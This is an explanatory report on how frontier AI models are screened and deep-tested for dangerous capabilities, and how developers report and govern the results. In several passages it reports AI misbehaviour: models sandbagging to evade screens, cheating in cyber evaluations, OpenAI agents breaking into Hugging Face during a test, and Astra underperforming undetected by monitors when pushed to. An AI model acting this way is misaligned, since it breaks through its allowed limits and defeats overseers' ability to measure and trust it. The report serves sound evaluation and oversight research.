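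A low token cap can make a screen miss a danger, since the longest tasks run out of tokens first. Time limits can have the same effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) examines Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which OpenAI's models scored much higher with one agent program than with another. Most of the gap closed when the slower program had more time, which suggests that the gap reflected speed more than ability. With longer limits, timeouts almost disappeared for most combinations of model and program, and the remaining failures were better evidence of inability. A screen should therefore count a run that hits its limit as unfinished rather than failed.

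This problem grows with each generation of models. In one analysis by McFadyen and colleagues, newer models could solve more tasks on all six benchmarks. On three of them, including AISI's narrower cyber tasks, the gains were clearly concentrated on harder tasks. A token cap large enough for last year's models may stop this year's models before they finish the very tasks they have learned to do.

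Saturated question sets cause the opposite problem. On AISI's questions, people with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. AISI reports that leading models have since far surpassed the experts in biology and are catching up fast in chemistry. If the alarm is set at expert level, every new leading model will trigger it. Mougan and colleagues would then move to a harder test. That is the safe response, but a screen that always leads to a deep test saves no money. In the worked example, if every screen raises an alarm, testers end up worse off than if they had not screened at all, because they have spent half the budget and learned nothing.

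Automated scoring can also make refusals look like inability. UK AISI asks developers for a helpful-only model and the option to switch safeguards off. A tester without that access can treat frequent refusals as a reason to test further, though this leads to more false alarms.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to handle, and screening is especially vulnerable to it. A model that hides its abilities during screening avoids the deeper tests that would otherwise have followed. Sandbagging could also defeat all six screens at once, whereas badly chosen tasks are more likely to cause scattered misses. AISI has run an exercise to evaluate ten methods of detecting it. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating can raise a model's score without the underlying skill, so worrying results need checking as well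 as reassuring ones.

### Predicting expensive results from cheap runs

Screens would be far more useful if scores from light tests could predict scores from deep ones. AISI says it is developing ways to forecast results at high token budgets from runs with lower budgets, and several research groups have published methods for related problems.

The largest savings come from replacing long tasks with short questions. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used the results of 14 models on 19 cheap question sets to choose 100 questions that best predicted scores on each of four agent benchmarks. A formula fitted to the other 13 models predicted each model's score with an average error of 3.8 percentage points. The predictions ranked pairs of models correctly 84% of the time, at less than 1% of the cost of the full benchmarks.

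SWE-bench Verified tests text-only software repairs, but the selection of questions for it relied heavily on visual puzzles and questions about web pages, because these best separated the strong models of the time. These questions tracked general differences between models more than skill at repairing software. Song and colleagues warn that errors may grow when a new model has a very different architecture or training method. This matters for safety screening, where the most important models to catch are unusual ones with one dangerous specialism.

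Testers can also save money by stopping runs early. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a method that learns from other agents' past runs to predict whether a run will succeed or fail. On SWE-bench Verified, it stopped about 35% of runs early and predicted their outcomes with 95% accuracy. This saved roughly 30% of the tokens and changed each agent's score by 1.1 percentage points on average. That error is small when comparing coding agents, but stopping a few runs that would have succeeded could matter much more in a dangerous capability test, where one success among many failures may be the most important result.

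AISI's optstop, an open-source tool released in 2026, takes a related approach by continuing tests where results are uncertain and stopping them where results are precise or stable. Testers should use such rules with care, because runs that all hit a low token cap can produce a precise score of zero.

Another line of work predicts how many tasks a model will solve when it gets many more attempts. The average success rate isn't enough for this. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts. If every task has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts at each will solve about 63% of the tasks. If one task in 50 has a 50% chance and the rest are practically impossible, 100 attempts at each will solve only about 2%.

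Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, therefore estimate how the chances vary between tasks. They describe the variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. The expected share of tasks solved within *k* attempts is then

1 − *B*(α, β + *k*) / *B*(α, β),

where *B* is the beta function. They checked their predictions against 10,000 recorded attempts per problem in programming, mathematics and harmful requests, and came closer to the truth than earlier methods. One of those sometimes predicted success rates above 100%, while another consistently guessed too low for large numbers of attempts.

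They also recommend giving more attempts to the tasks on which the model has succeeded least. For a simpler estimator, their formula gives the most attempts to tasks whose chance of success is near 1/(2*k*), or 0.5% when *k* is 100. A screen that stops after a few failures gives the fewest attempts to the tasks on which the model struggles most. The method assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same non-zero chance of success, so it does not cover agents that learn from earlier mistakes. Kazdan and colleagues also could not measure chances below one in 10,000. The method can help predict what more attempts would achieve, but not what better tools or a larger token budget would.

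*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) addresses a similar problem, in which a test uses a thousand queries but the public will send millions. Each query has some probability of producing the harmful behaviour, and most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The method measures how those probabilities rise from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.1%, then extrapolates. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of misuse cases. That is accurate enough to decide which domain to examine next, but less useful for declaring one safe, since a forecast of one in 10,000 could mean a true risk of one in 1,000.

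Forecasts may also understate capabilities when they rely on weakly elicited results. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, predicted agents' scores from models' release dates and their ratings in a public comparison. They made one forecast from results with a simple scaffold and another that added the best published results. For January 2026, the two forecasts were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and 55% and 66% on Cybench, a set of cyber tasks. Pimpale and colleagues suspect that the cyber gap was smaller because researchers had put less work into eliciting cyber skills. If they are right, a small gap between results from low-effort and high-effort elicitation can be a sign of shallow testing.

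Extending a curve from small token budgets to large ones is risky too. In *When Agents Slow Down*, the benefit of each tenfold increase in tokens first grew and then shrank. A tester could therefore underestimate the benefit of a larger budget by extending the early part of the curve, and would overestimate it by extending the steepest part.

### When the deep test is in a laboratory

The gap between the resources needed for a screen and for a deep test is widest in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reports a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory and notes that such studies can take months to plan and run. That is far longer than the six weeks in the worked example, so a false alarm in biology wastes an especially large share of the evaluation budget.

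AISI has tried to build a test between light screening and deep testing. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes automated tests in which a model writes complete instructions for a laboratory procedure and another model grades them against an expert's rubric. One task was to modify a petunia's genes. The automatic grader judged 86% of the answers from OpenAI's o1-preview feasible. When human experts checked a small sample of passing answers from a range of models, they marked down more than 70%, often because the instructions named only a generic type of DNA carrier. The grader can also mark down a valid method that is missing from its rubric. Little of the work on one rubric carries over to another procedure, so the tests are hard to extend. Pencharz and colleagues were also unsure whether the results predict how much a model would help someone in a real laboratory.

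Two studies of novices using AI, one on screen and one in a laboratory, had very different results. Scale AI, a company that supplies data for AI, ran the on-screen study. Novices with AI models beat those with only the internet on nearly all tasks, and beat experts on several. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 novices spend eight weeks in a laboratory on tasks that model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose AI models that did well on relevant biology benchmarks and used them without the usual safety filters. Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it.

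A screen based on written tests would have raised an alarm here that the laboratory trial did not confirm, but the trial does not show that the alarm was false. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to measure a difference well. Participants with AI got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and a later analysis estimated the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues also tested models that are now well over a year old.

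AISI's results suggest the opposite. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. AISI's internal studies also found that novices could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. Writing a workable procedure is easier than carrying one out, which may explain part of the difference.

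A deep test is worth its cost only if it measures something the screen did not. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes expert testing because it often ends as soon as a model produces harmful content, and rarely checks what the same people could have done with a web search. If a written test has already flagged a model, this kind of expert testing mostly confirms that the model can write dangerous text. Expert testing can also miss risks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that risks are not necessarily low just because expert testers found none, particularly if those testers had little access or few resources.

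### Finding out what a screen misses

These studies mostly cover what happens after a screen flags a danger. They provide much less evidence about the dangers a screen misses, because testers rarely follow a clean screen with a deep test. Testers can therefore run a programme for years and learn a lot about its false alarms without finding out how many dangers it has missed.

Deeply testing a random selection of cleared domains is a slow way to find dangers the screen missed. If the screen catches 80% of dangers, a cleared domain has a 2.4% chance of containing one, and a deep test would find it only 78% of the time. Testers would need more than 50 deep tests, on average, to find one missed danger.

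A cheaper way to check a screen is to take models that have already shown a dangerous ability in a deep test and see whether the screen would have flagged them. Checking the effect of token and cost limits this way needs no new runs. *Beyond Success Rate* uses completed runs to work out what the score would have been under a lower spending limit. It found that a cheap run would have been nearly enough for its test of investigating attacks, but often not for Cybench. A developer or institute that has kept its old runs could make the same comparison in every domain where the tests use agents, and repeat it as new models arrive.

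## How clean results are reported and read

Most people who rely on an evaluation see only a few lines about it in a company's report, and how they read those lines can change whether deep or broad testing is better. In the worked example, the deep plan left less false assurance than the broad one if readers treated untested domains as unknown, but more if they assumed the whole model had been cleared. Readers can also overestimate how much a clean result from a light test shows.

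### What a clean result takes for granted

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists three assumptions that must hold before a clean result on an existing model can count as evidence of safety. The evaluators must have thought of every way the model could cause harm. Their proxy tasks must be valid, meaning that a model that fails the proxy could not succeed at the dangerous task. And their elicitation must have brought out what the model can really do.

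Failure at a proxy task shows that a model can't do the real task only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the real task. Suppose a test asks a model to write an exploit from scratch, but an attacker could get the same result by asking it to adapt a published one. A model that fails this test may still be dangerous.

If the three assumptions are independent, the chance that testing catches a danger is roughly the product of the chances that each one holds. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the testers thought of the relevant threat, an 80% chance that their proxy would reveal it and a 70% chance that their elicitation was good enough. They would catch about 50% of dangers. Raising the last figure to 95% would bring the total to 68%, but even perfect elicitation could not raise it above 72%, because the testers would still miss threats they had not tested or had tested with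 the wrong task.

Narrow testing fails mainly on threat modelling. A team that spends its whole budget on biology may satisfy all three assumptions there, but a claim that the model as a whole is not dangerous also depends on cyber attack, loss of control and every other risk domain. Testing many domains lightly does better on threat modelling, although one or two scenarios per domain still leave large gaps. Its main weakness is elicitation, and a quick quiz is often a poor proxy too.

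Neither deep nor broad testing works well when the danger is a model acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators might be able to justify all three assumptions for deliberate misuse, but not for an autonomous model, which might find ways to cause harm that no person has considered. The same amount of testing should therefore reassure readers less about loss of control than about misuse by amateurs.

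Clean results also go out of date. To judge whether the next model will be safe, developers test today's models for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills that should appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that precursors do come first and that the gap in training compute between precursors and dangerous capabilities is wide enough for testers to notice in time. They argue that nobody can rigorously justify either of these two assumptions at present.

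### Scores without an argument

Company reports have often left readers to supply these assumptions. Stein-Perlman's main complaint in a 2025 critique, which also covered weak elicitation, was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published scores and conclusions but seldom explained how the scores led to the conclusions.

OpenAI described its models as on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model did well on one of four biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI did not explain why it thought o3 could not yet give such help. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear abilities, but it published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below its thresholds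 of concern without making clear which of its many thresholds the conclusion depended on.

The cyber results had the same problem. OpenAI argued that its models solved too few professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research system solved 70% of them. OpenAI did not say what score would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on three simulated networks, two of which the older model had already passed. Google DeepMind's cyber scores were low enough to make its conclusion plausible, but it gave no threshold either.

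Stein-Perlman proposes that companies explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which should be easy compared with improving elicitation. This would certainly cost less, but a company that names a threshold in advance may later have to admit that its model has crossed it, so it has a commercial reason to stay vague.

None of the three companies seems to have published a point-by-point reply. Anthropic has since changed how it reports some risks, though it may have had other reasons. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by the company's deployed models was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the argument with an internal review and one by METR.

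The company's later reports go further. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the argument about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the threat modelling is sufficient, and another is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is close to the assumption of adequate elicitation. In a section on limitations, Anthropic concedes that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that abilities might change suddenly with scale, and that models may recognise tests more often than it thinks. None of the eight claims is about whether the test tasks are valid proxies, although the last limitation bears on that question.

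This is an improvement, because outsiders can now dispute a particular claim instead of guessing at the reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who had been sceptical of such reports, changed his mind because of the new detail. But the improvement is clearest at one company and for misalignment, whereas Stein-Perlman's examples came from biology and cyber security. It is much less clear that the ordinary system cards companies publish with each model have improved as much.

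Writing in September about the risk of losing control of AI, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies across the industry do not make structured, standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

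METR's reviews offer the best check on whether the new reports justify their conclusions. In four reviews published in 2026, METR agreed each time that the risk was low or very low, but it had serious reservations about the evidence or how Anthropic presented it.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the model had been in public use for weeks without a major incident, but it found several of the report's supporting claims weak.

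In May, METR (2026) was harsher about Anthropic's case that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the argument left out the danger of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the original report alone. It agreed because later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of such automation, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

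Nobody has evidence of this kind when deciding whether to release a model, but it can still be used to correct a report afterwards. In a June progress report, METR (2026) lists "noteworthy absences of evidence" among its sources, alongside eight open-ended challenges for AI agents that included hacking METR's own infrastructure.

The October review (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*) assessed the misalignment argument in Anthropic's August report. In that report, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low". The reviewers called their work relatively lightweight because they had only the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and its feedback led to only minor changes.

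Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

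If a method would return "low" whatever the true risk was, its result is no evidence. Reassurance then has to come from evidence that the models' capabilities are limited, and that evidence is getting weaker. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's commentary on the report published on ai.rud.is, notes that Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low" but with less conviction than before, because models had saturated its best task-based tests.

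METR had the same difficulty with Mythos 5, one of the models in the August report. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping for a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but did not get one. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, because it sometimes misread subtle instructions, chose poor measures of success on an open-ended task and seemed to be roughly on trend. These are reasonable grounds, but they depend much more on judgement than a failed test would.

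METR had far more access for its work on automated research, which it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) draws on a private version of the report and much other confidential data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. But the public cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

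### What readers make of the results

There is little direct evidence of how officials, journalists or executives interpret clean results. A good study would show them the same findings in different formats, then ask how likely they think danger is in each domain, including the untested ones, but nobody seems to have published one. In the worked example, 83% of readers must be careless for the broad plan to be the better choice, and that threshold can't yet be compared with any measured figure.

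The closest evidence is a January note published by METR (2026), in which a main author on its study of long software tasks complains that many people overstate the precision of the study's measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. Some think a model's time horizon is how long it can work independently, when it refers to how long the tasks would take a person. These readers are overconfident about a measured ability, which is a different mistake from treating an untested domain as safe, but the note suggests that many people skim the caveats.

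Other readers are more careful. The Decoder's headline, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, is about the limits of the test, and the article reports both METR's estimate for an early version of Mythos Preview, a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and the 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. In Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the heading for METR's October review mentions both METR's doubts about the method and its agreement that risk was low. Both pieces are by specialist writers, so they are poor evidence of how a minister's office or a board of directors would read the same documents.

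Even a careful reader cannot correct for uncertainty that a company leaves out. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic published in August about AI speeding up its research with what METR read in the private version. Anthropic told the public that the work was significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the estimate but gave readers a firmer impression than Anthropic's analysis supported.

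### What a report could state

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that anyone who makes a claim about an AI system has a duty to support it, to limit reliance on it to what the evidence warrants, and to allow effective challenge and correction. The second duty matters most for the choice between depth and coverage. The table compares some ways to limit reliance.

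| What the report adds | Misreading it corrects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Token and time limits, with the number of tasks and attempts | A light pass looks like a thorough one | How much more effort would have changed the score |
| A capability curve | The score at the token cap looks like the model's limit | Gains from better tools or fine-tuning |
| A list of untested domains, and of untested threats in the others | A domain nobody mentions looks safe | Threats nobody has thought of |
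| Confidence for each domain | One overall verdict hides uneven testing | Whether that confidence is justified |
| The result that would have changed the conclusion | A score looks like an argument | Whether the threshold is sensible |
| A statement of what was redacted and whether it mattered | The public evidence looks complete | The redacted evidence itself |

Stating limits and publishing capability curves mostly help broad programmes, whose main risk is that readers trust light tests too much. METR's summary of its work on Mythos 5 is a good example. In less than a page, METR gives the number of tasks, admits that they did not produce an upper bound, and explains that a more confident assessment would need more time, more evaluations and more information from the developer.

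A list of untested domains is more useful for deep programmes, provided it also names the untested threats within each tested domain. A statement about redactions also shows readers where evidence is missing. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR states that it redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes it.

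Stating confidence for each domain would help readers of either kind of programme, but words such as "low" are hard to use. The chance that the test would have missed a real danger, *m*, is more useful because readers who disagree about the initial risk can each apply it to their own estimate. After two weeks of testing in the worked example, a reader who started at 10% should end at about 6%, and one who started at 30% should end at about 21%. Testers rarely know *m*, and if they have no estimate they should say so, because *m* could be close to 1.

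Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to go beyond disclosure by having outside experts review developers' published assumptions and justifications, and by stopping development of high-risk systems if the justifications are inadequate. They also believe that nobody can currently justify the assumptions for autonomous systems, so their rule would stop development of those systems until testing improved. A regulator unwilling to go that far could still require developers to publish their assumptions and justifications for expert review. That would reduce false assurance only if the reviewers judged whether the evidence supported each claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* warns that a completed documentation checklist cannot show that the evidence supports the claims, and recommends independent assessment where the consequences are severe, the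 assumptions are contested or the institution's incentives threaten a credible review.

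## How developers and the rules that bind them divide effort

Developers' safety frameworks (published policies on severe risks) set out which risk domains they will test before releasing a model. OpenAI's framework has changed most clearly. In 2023, the company planned deep tests in four domains. In 2025, it switched to automated tests of every major model in three domains, with deep tests when its advisers want more evidence. European rules call for both wide coverage and deep testing.

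### OpenAI's plan to "go deep"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four categories of risk: cyber security; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI wanted the smallest set of tripwires that would catch any catastrophe it could reasonably imagine. It planned to "go deep" in each category while watching more broadly for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody had listed yet.

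OpenAI worked by category, which let it give each kind of misuse its own specialists, prompts and fine-tuned models. It also expected abilities to improve at different rates in different domains, so it planned to act as soon as any one category reached a threshold. If abilities do improve unevenly, deep tests in a few domains are a poor guide to the others.

To elicit a model's capabilities, OpenAI promised to test versions without safeguards, fine-tuned for each kind of misuse. It would repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled. In one of its example scenarios, staff discover a much better prompting technique and therefore forecast that the next model will reach the highest level of cyber risk within six months.

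OpenAI's plan for unknown risks was much vaguer. Its Preparedness team would monitor misuse, follow research and propose new categories in a monthly report, but the framework describes no tests for finding unknown risks. In a sample scorecard with invented ratings, OpenAI rated unknown unknowns "low" alongside its ratings for the four tracked categories. On a real scorecard, that rating could lead readers to believe OpenAI had cleared risks that nobody had thought of.

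### Fewer domains and faster tests

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), appeared in April 2025. The table compares the two.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracked categories | Cyber security; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Biology and chemistry; cyber security; AI self-improvement |
| Other risks | A continuing search for unknown risks | Five research categories, with periodic reviews |
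| When to test | Before, during and after training, and whenever effective compute more than doubles | Before deployment, and during development if forecasts justify it |
| Fine-tuning for misuse | For each kind of misuse | Depends on the access users will have, for example if OpenAI releases the model's weights |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of the scorecard evaluations | Independent tests if OpenAI thinks a model needs deeper testing, when available and feasible |

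OpenAI said it made the change partly because it was releasing better models more often, since advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training. It wanted automated tests that could keep up with that pace, which it called "scalable evaluations", and periodic "deep dives" to check those tests. A deep dive might involve expert testers, a laboratory study or an outside evaluator.

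OpenAI runs the automated tests on every covered model and sets in advance the score on each test that would suggest danger. An internal Safety Advisory Group then reads the results and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a deep dive. If the scores stay below the warning levels, the group may recommend no further action. Periodic deep dives could reveal how often the automated tests miss a danger, but OpenAI set no schedule for them.

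Frequent releases are still a problem for deep testing. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. A laboratory study that takes months to plan and run cannot fit between two such releases, so its results will usually describe an older model.

### What OpenAI stopped tracking

OpenAI's 2025 framework makes a risk a tracked category only if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible route from the AI ability to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testers must be able to measure the ability. The worst case must be severe, and it must be something people could not already bring about with the tools of about 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

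OpenAI put five other abilities in research categories, for which it would develop threat models and tests. Two were parts of the old autonomy category: acting for long periods without human direction, and surviving and replicating independently. The others were sandbagging, undermining safeguards, and helping to create nuclear or radiological threats.

The measurability criterion directs the testing budget to domains where good tests already exist. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats to the research list because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get. Under the allocation rule, a domain that is very slow to test can get no share of a small budget even when the possible harm is enormous. OpenAI's choice may be sensible for a company without access to classified information,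 but it leaves the testing to someone else.

OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion risks did not meet the framework's definition of severe harm and that many needed solutions across society. It would handle them through usage rules, research and investigations of misuse. Sixteen months earlier, however, OpenAI had described the highest level of persuasive ability as a powerful weapon for controlling nation states, and it did not explain why a danger of that size no longer qualified. The narrower claim that current models were nowhere near that level is easier to defend, but it would justify testing persuasion lightly rather than not at all, since a company that stops testing may not notice when the claim stops being true.

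In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the revision downgraded or excluded key risk areas, and warned readers that OpenAI's list of changes was incomplete.

OpenAI also narrowed its coverage within a domain. According to a footnote in the 2025 framework, it will prioritise biological tests, because biological threats could be more severe, and use them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. This saves effort, but someone who reads that a model fell below the threshold for "biological and chemical" capabilities may not realise that the conclusion about chemical weapons rests largely on biological tests.

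### How hard OpenAI promises to try

OpenAI aims to measure the full capability that the attackers in its threat models could draw out of a model. It tests with the highest system settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model can do, because methods keep improving.

OpenAI's commitment to fine-tuning has weakened. In 2023 it planned to fine-tune for each kind of misuse. Its 2025 framework gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers should do if the company is going to release the model's weights, the files needed to run or retrain it. Testing without fine-tuning makes sense for an amateur who can only use the model through OpenAI's website, but it underestimates what someone who steals the weights could do. It also gives up the method that best recovered hidden abilities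 in *The Elicitation Game*. OpenAI includes sandbagging on the framework's research list and suggests using elicitation that overcomes it or assuming a cautiously high score.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, complains instead that the framework contains almost nothing about the evaluations themselves. Outsiders have to look for them in OpenAI's system cards, and the critique calls those tests a mixed bag. The complaint is slightly unfair, since the framework has passages on scaffolds and refusals, but it sets no minimum number of tasks, attempts or tokens, so a company could meet its terms with very different amounts of work.

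### A test result with consequences

In August 2026 a model came close to Critical, the highest level in OpenAI's framework, for the first time. OpenAI had made the level's cyber definition easier to test in 2025. The 2023 definition required a model to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "across all software projects", which no finite set of tests could show. The 2025 definition requires it to do so in many well-protected, real-world critical systems. Under both definitions, a model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a broad goal.

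OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company concluded from a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, that it could not rule out Astra meeting the Critical threshold. It applied stricter controls without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold. Applying controls before confirmation is the right way to treat an uncertain result near a severe threshold. The case also shows automated tests and expert judgement working together in a domain that OpenAI was already watching closely.

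Evaluation results seem to have influenced OpenAI's decisions here, although Stein-Perlman had doubted that such results would do much to change what companies decide. Their effect is hard to isolate because, in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the incident and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models intended for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs.

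Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to respond to a Critical result by halting further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, eleven days after deciding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI still described the update as future work. Its system card for GPT-6.2, published in November, uses the same three tracked categories.

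The incident has also made deep cyber testing more expensive. OpenAI now requires strict isolation for programs that run code written by a model, and it monitors every training run and evaluation in which a model at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, uses tools. It estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the model, though the figure varies a lot. The delays may matter more, because many Astra training and evaluation jobs had to wait until staff moved them to more secure systems.

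Astra also made clean results harder to trust. OpenAI found that when it pushed the model to underperform in evaluations without being caught, its monitors missed the underperformance. This makes OpenAI's weaker commitment to fine-tuning more concerning, though it does not show that Astra hides abilities unprompted, and OpenAI judged the model better aligned than its predecessor.

### What the newest system cards add

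OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups its capability tests by the threshold they help to assess, and lists the rest as "additional informational assessments". This partly answers the complaint that companies publish scores without explaining what they are for. The groups also show which levels of risk OpenAI tests for in each area. Biology has tests for both the High and Critical levels. Cyber security has tests for Critical only, which is reasonable now that OpenAI's models have reached it. AI self-improvement has a heading for High tests but none for Critical ones, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has already met the High threshold. In Bova and colleagues' model, a tester in that position can follow progress near the current level but may be late to notice a jump to the next one.

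Several of the new biology tests are exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model must predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 results from seven academics. They are unpublished, so the model cannot have seen the answers in training, but 21 is too few to measure small differences between models. In another test, from Sequitur Research, the model had to plan changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory, then design checks on its own results. These tests are closer to real research than a quiz is, and they cost much less than a laboratory trial.

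Anthropic releases its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cyber security. The company released version 5.2 the same way in November. The table compares version 5.2 with GPT-6.2 Astra, using ratings and tests reported in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and in SecureBio's report.

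| | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Capability domains | Biology and chemistry; cyber security; AI self-improvement | Biology; automated AI research; cyber security |
| Company's ratings | High in biology and chemistry; Critical in cyber security; High in AI self-improvement | Below the second biology threshold and the threshold for automated research; misalignment risk "low" |
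| Example of deeper work | Simulated laboratory task | Exercise with expert teams |
| Time limit | 15 business days for SecureBio's work | 16 hours for the expert exercise |
| Outside testers | SecureBio and Sequitur Research on biology; UK AISI on alignment | METR on capabilities; UK AISI |

OpenAI and Anthropic test for similar risks but attach different consequences to the results. OpenAI treats cyber security as a tracked category, with a threshold that can stop a release. Anthropic reports its cyber tests in a separate chapter from the evaluations under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It examines malicious influence campaigns as part of its work on how safely the model acts as an agent. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities in its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion.

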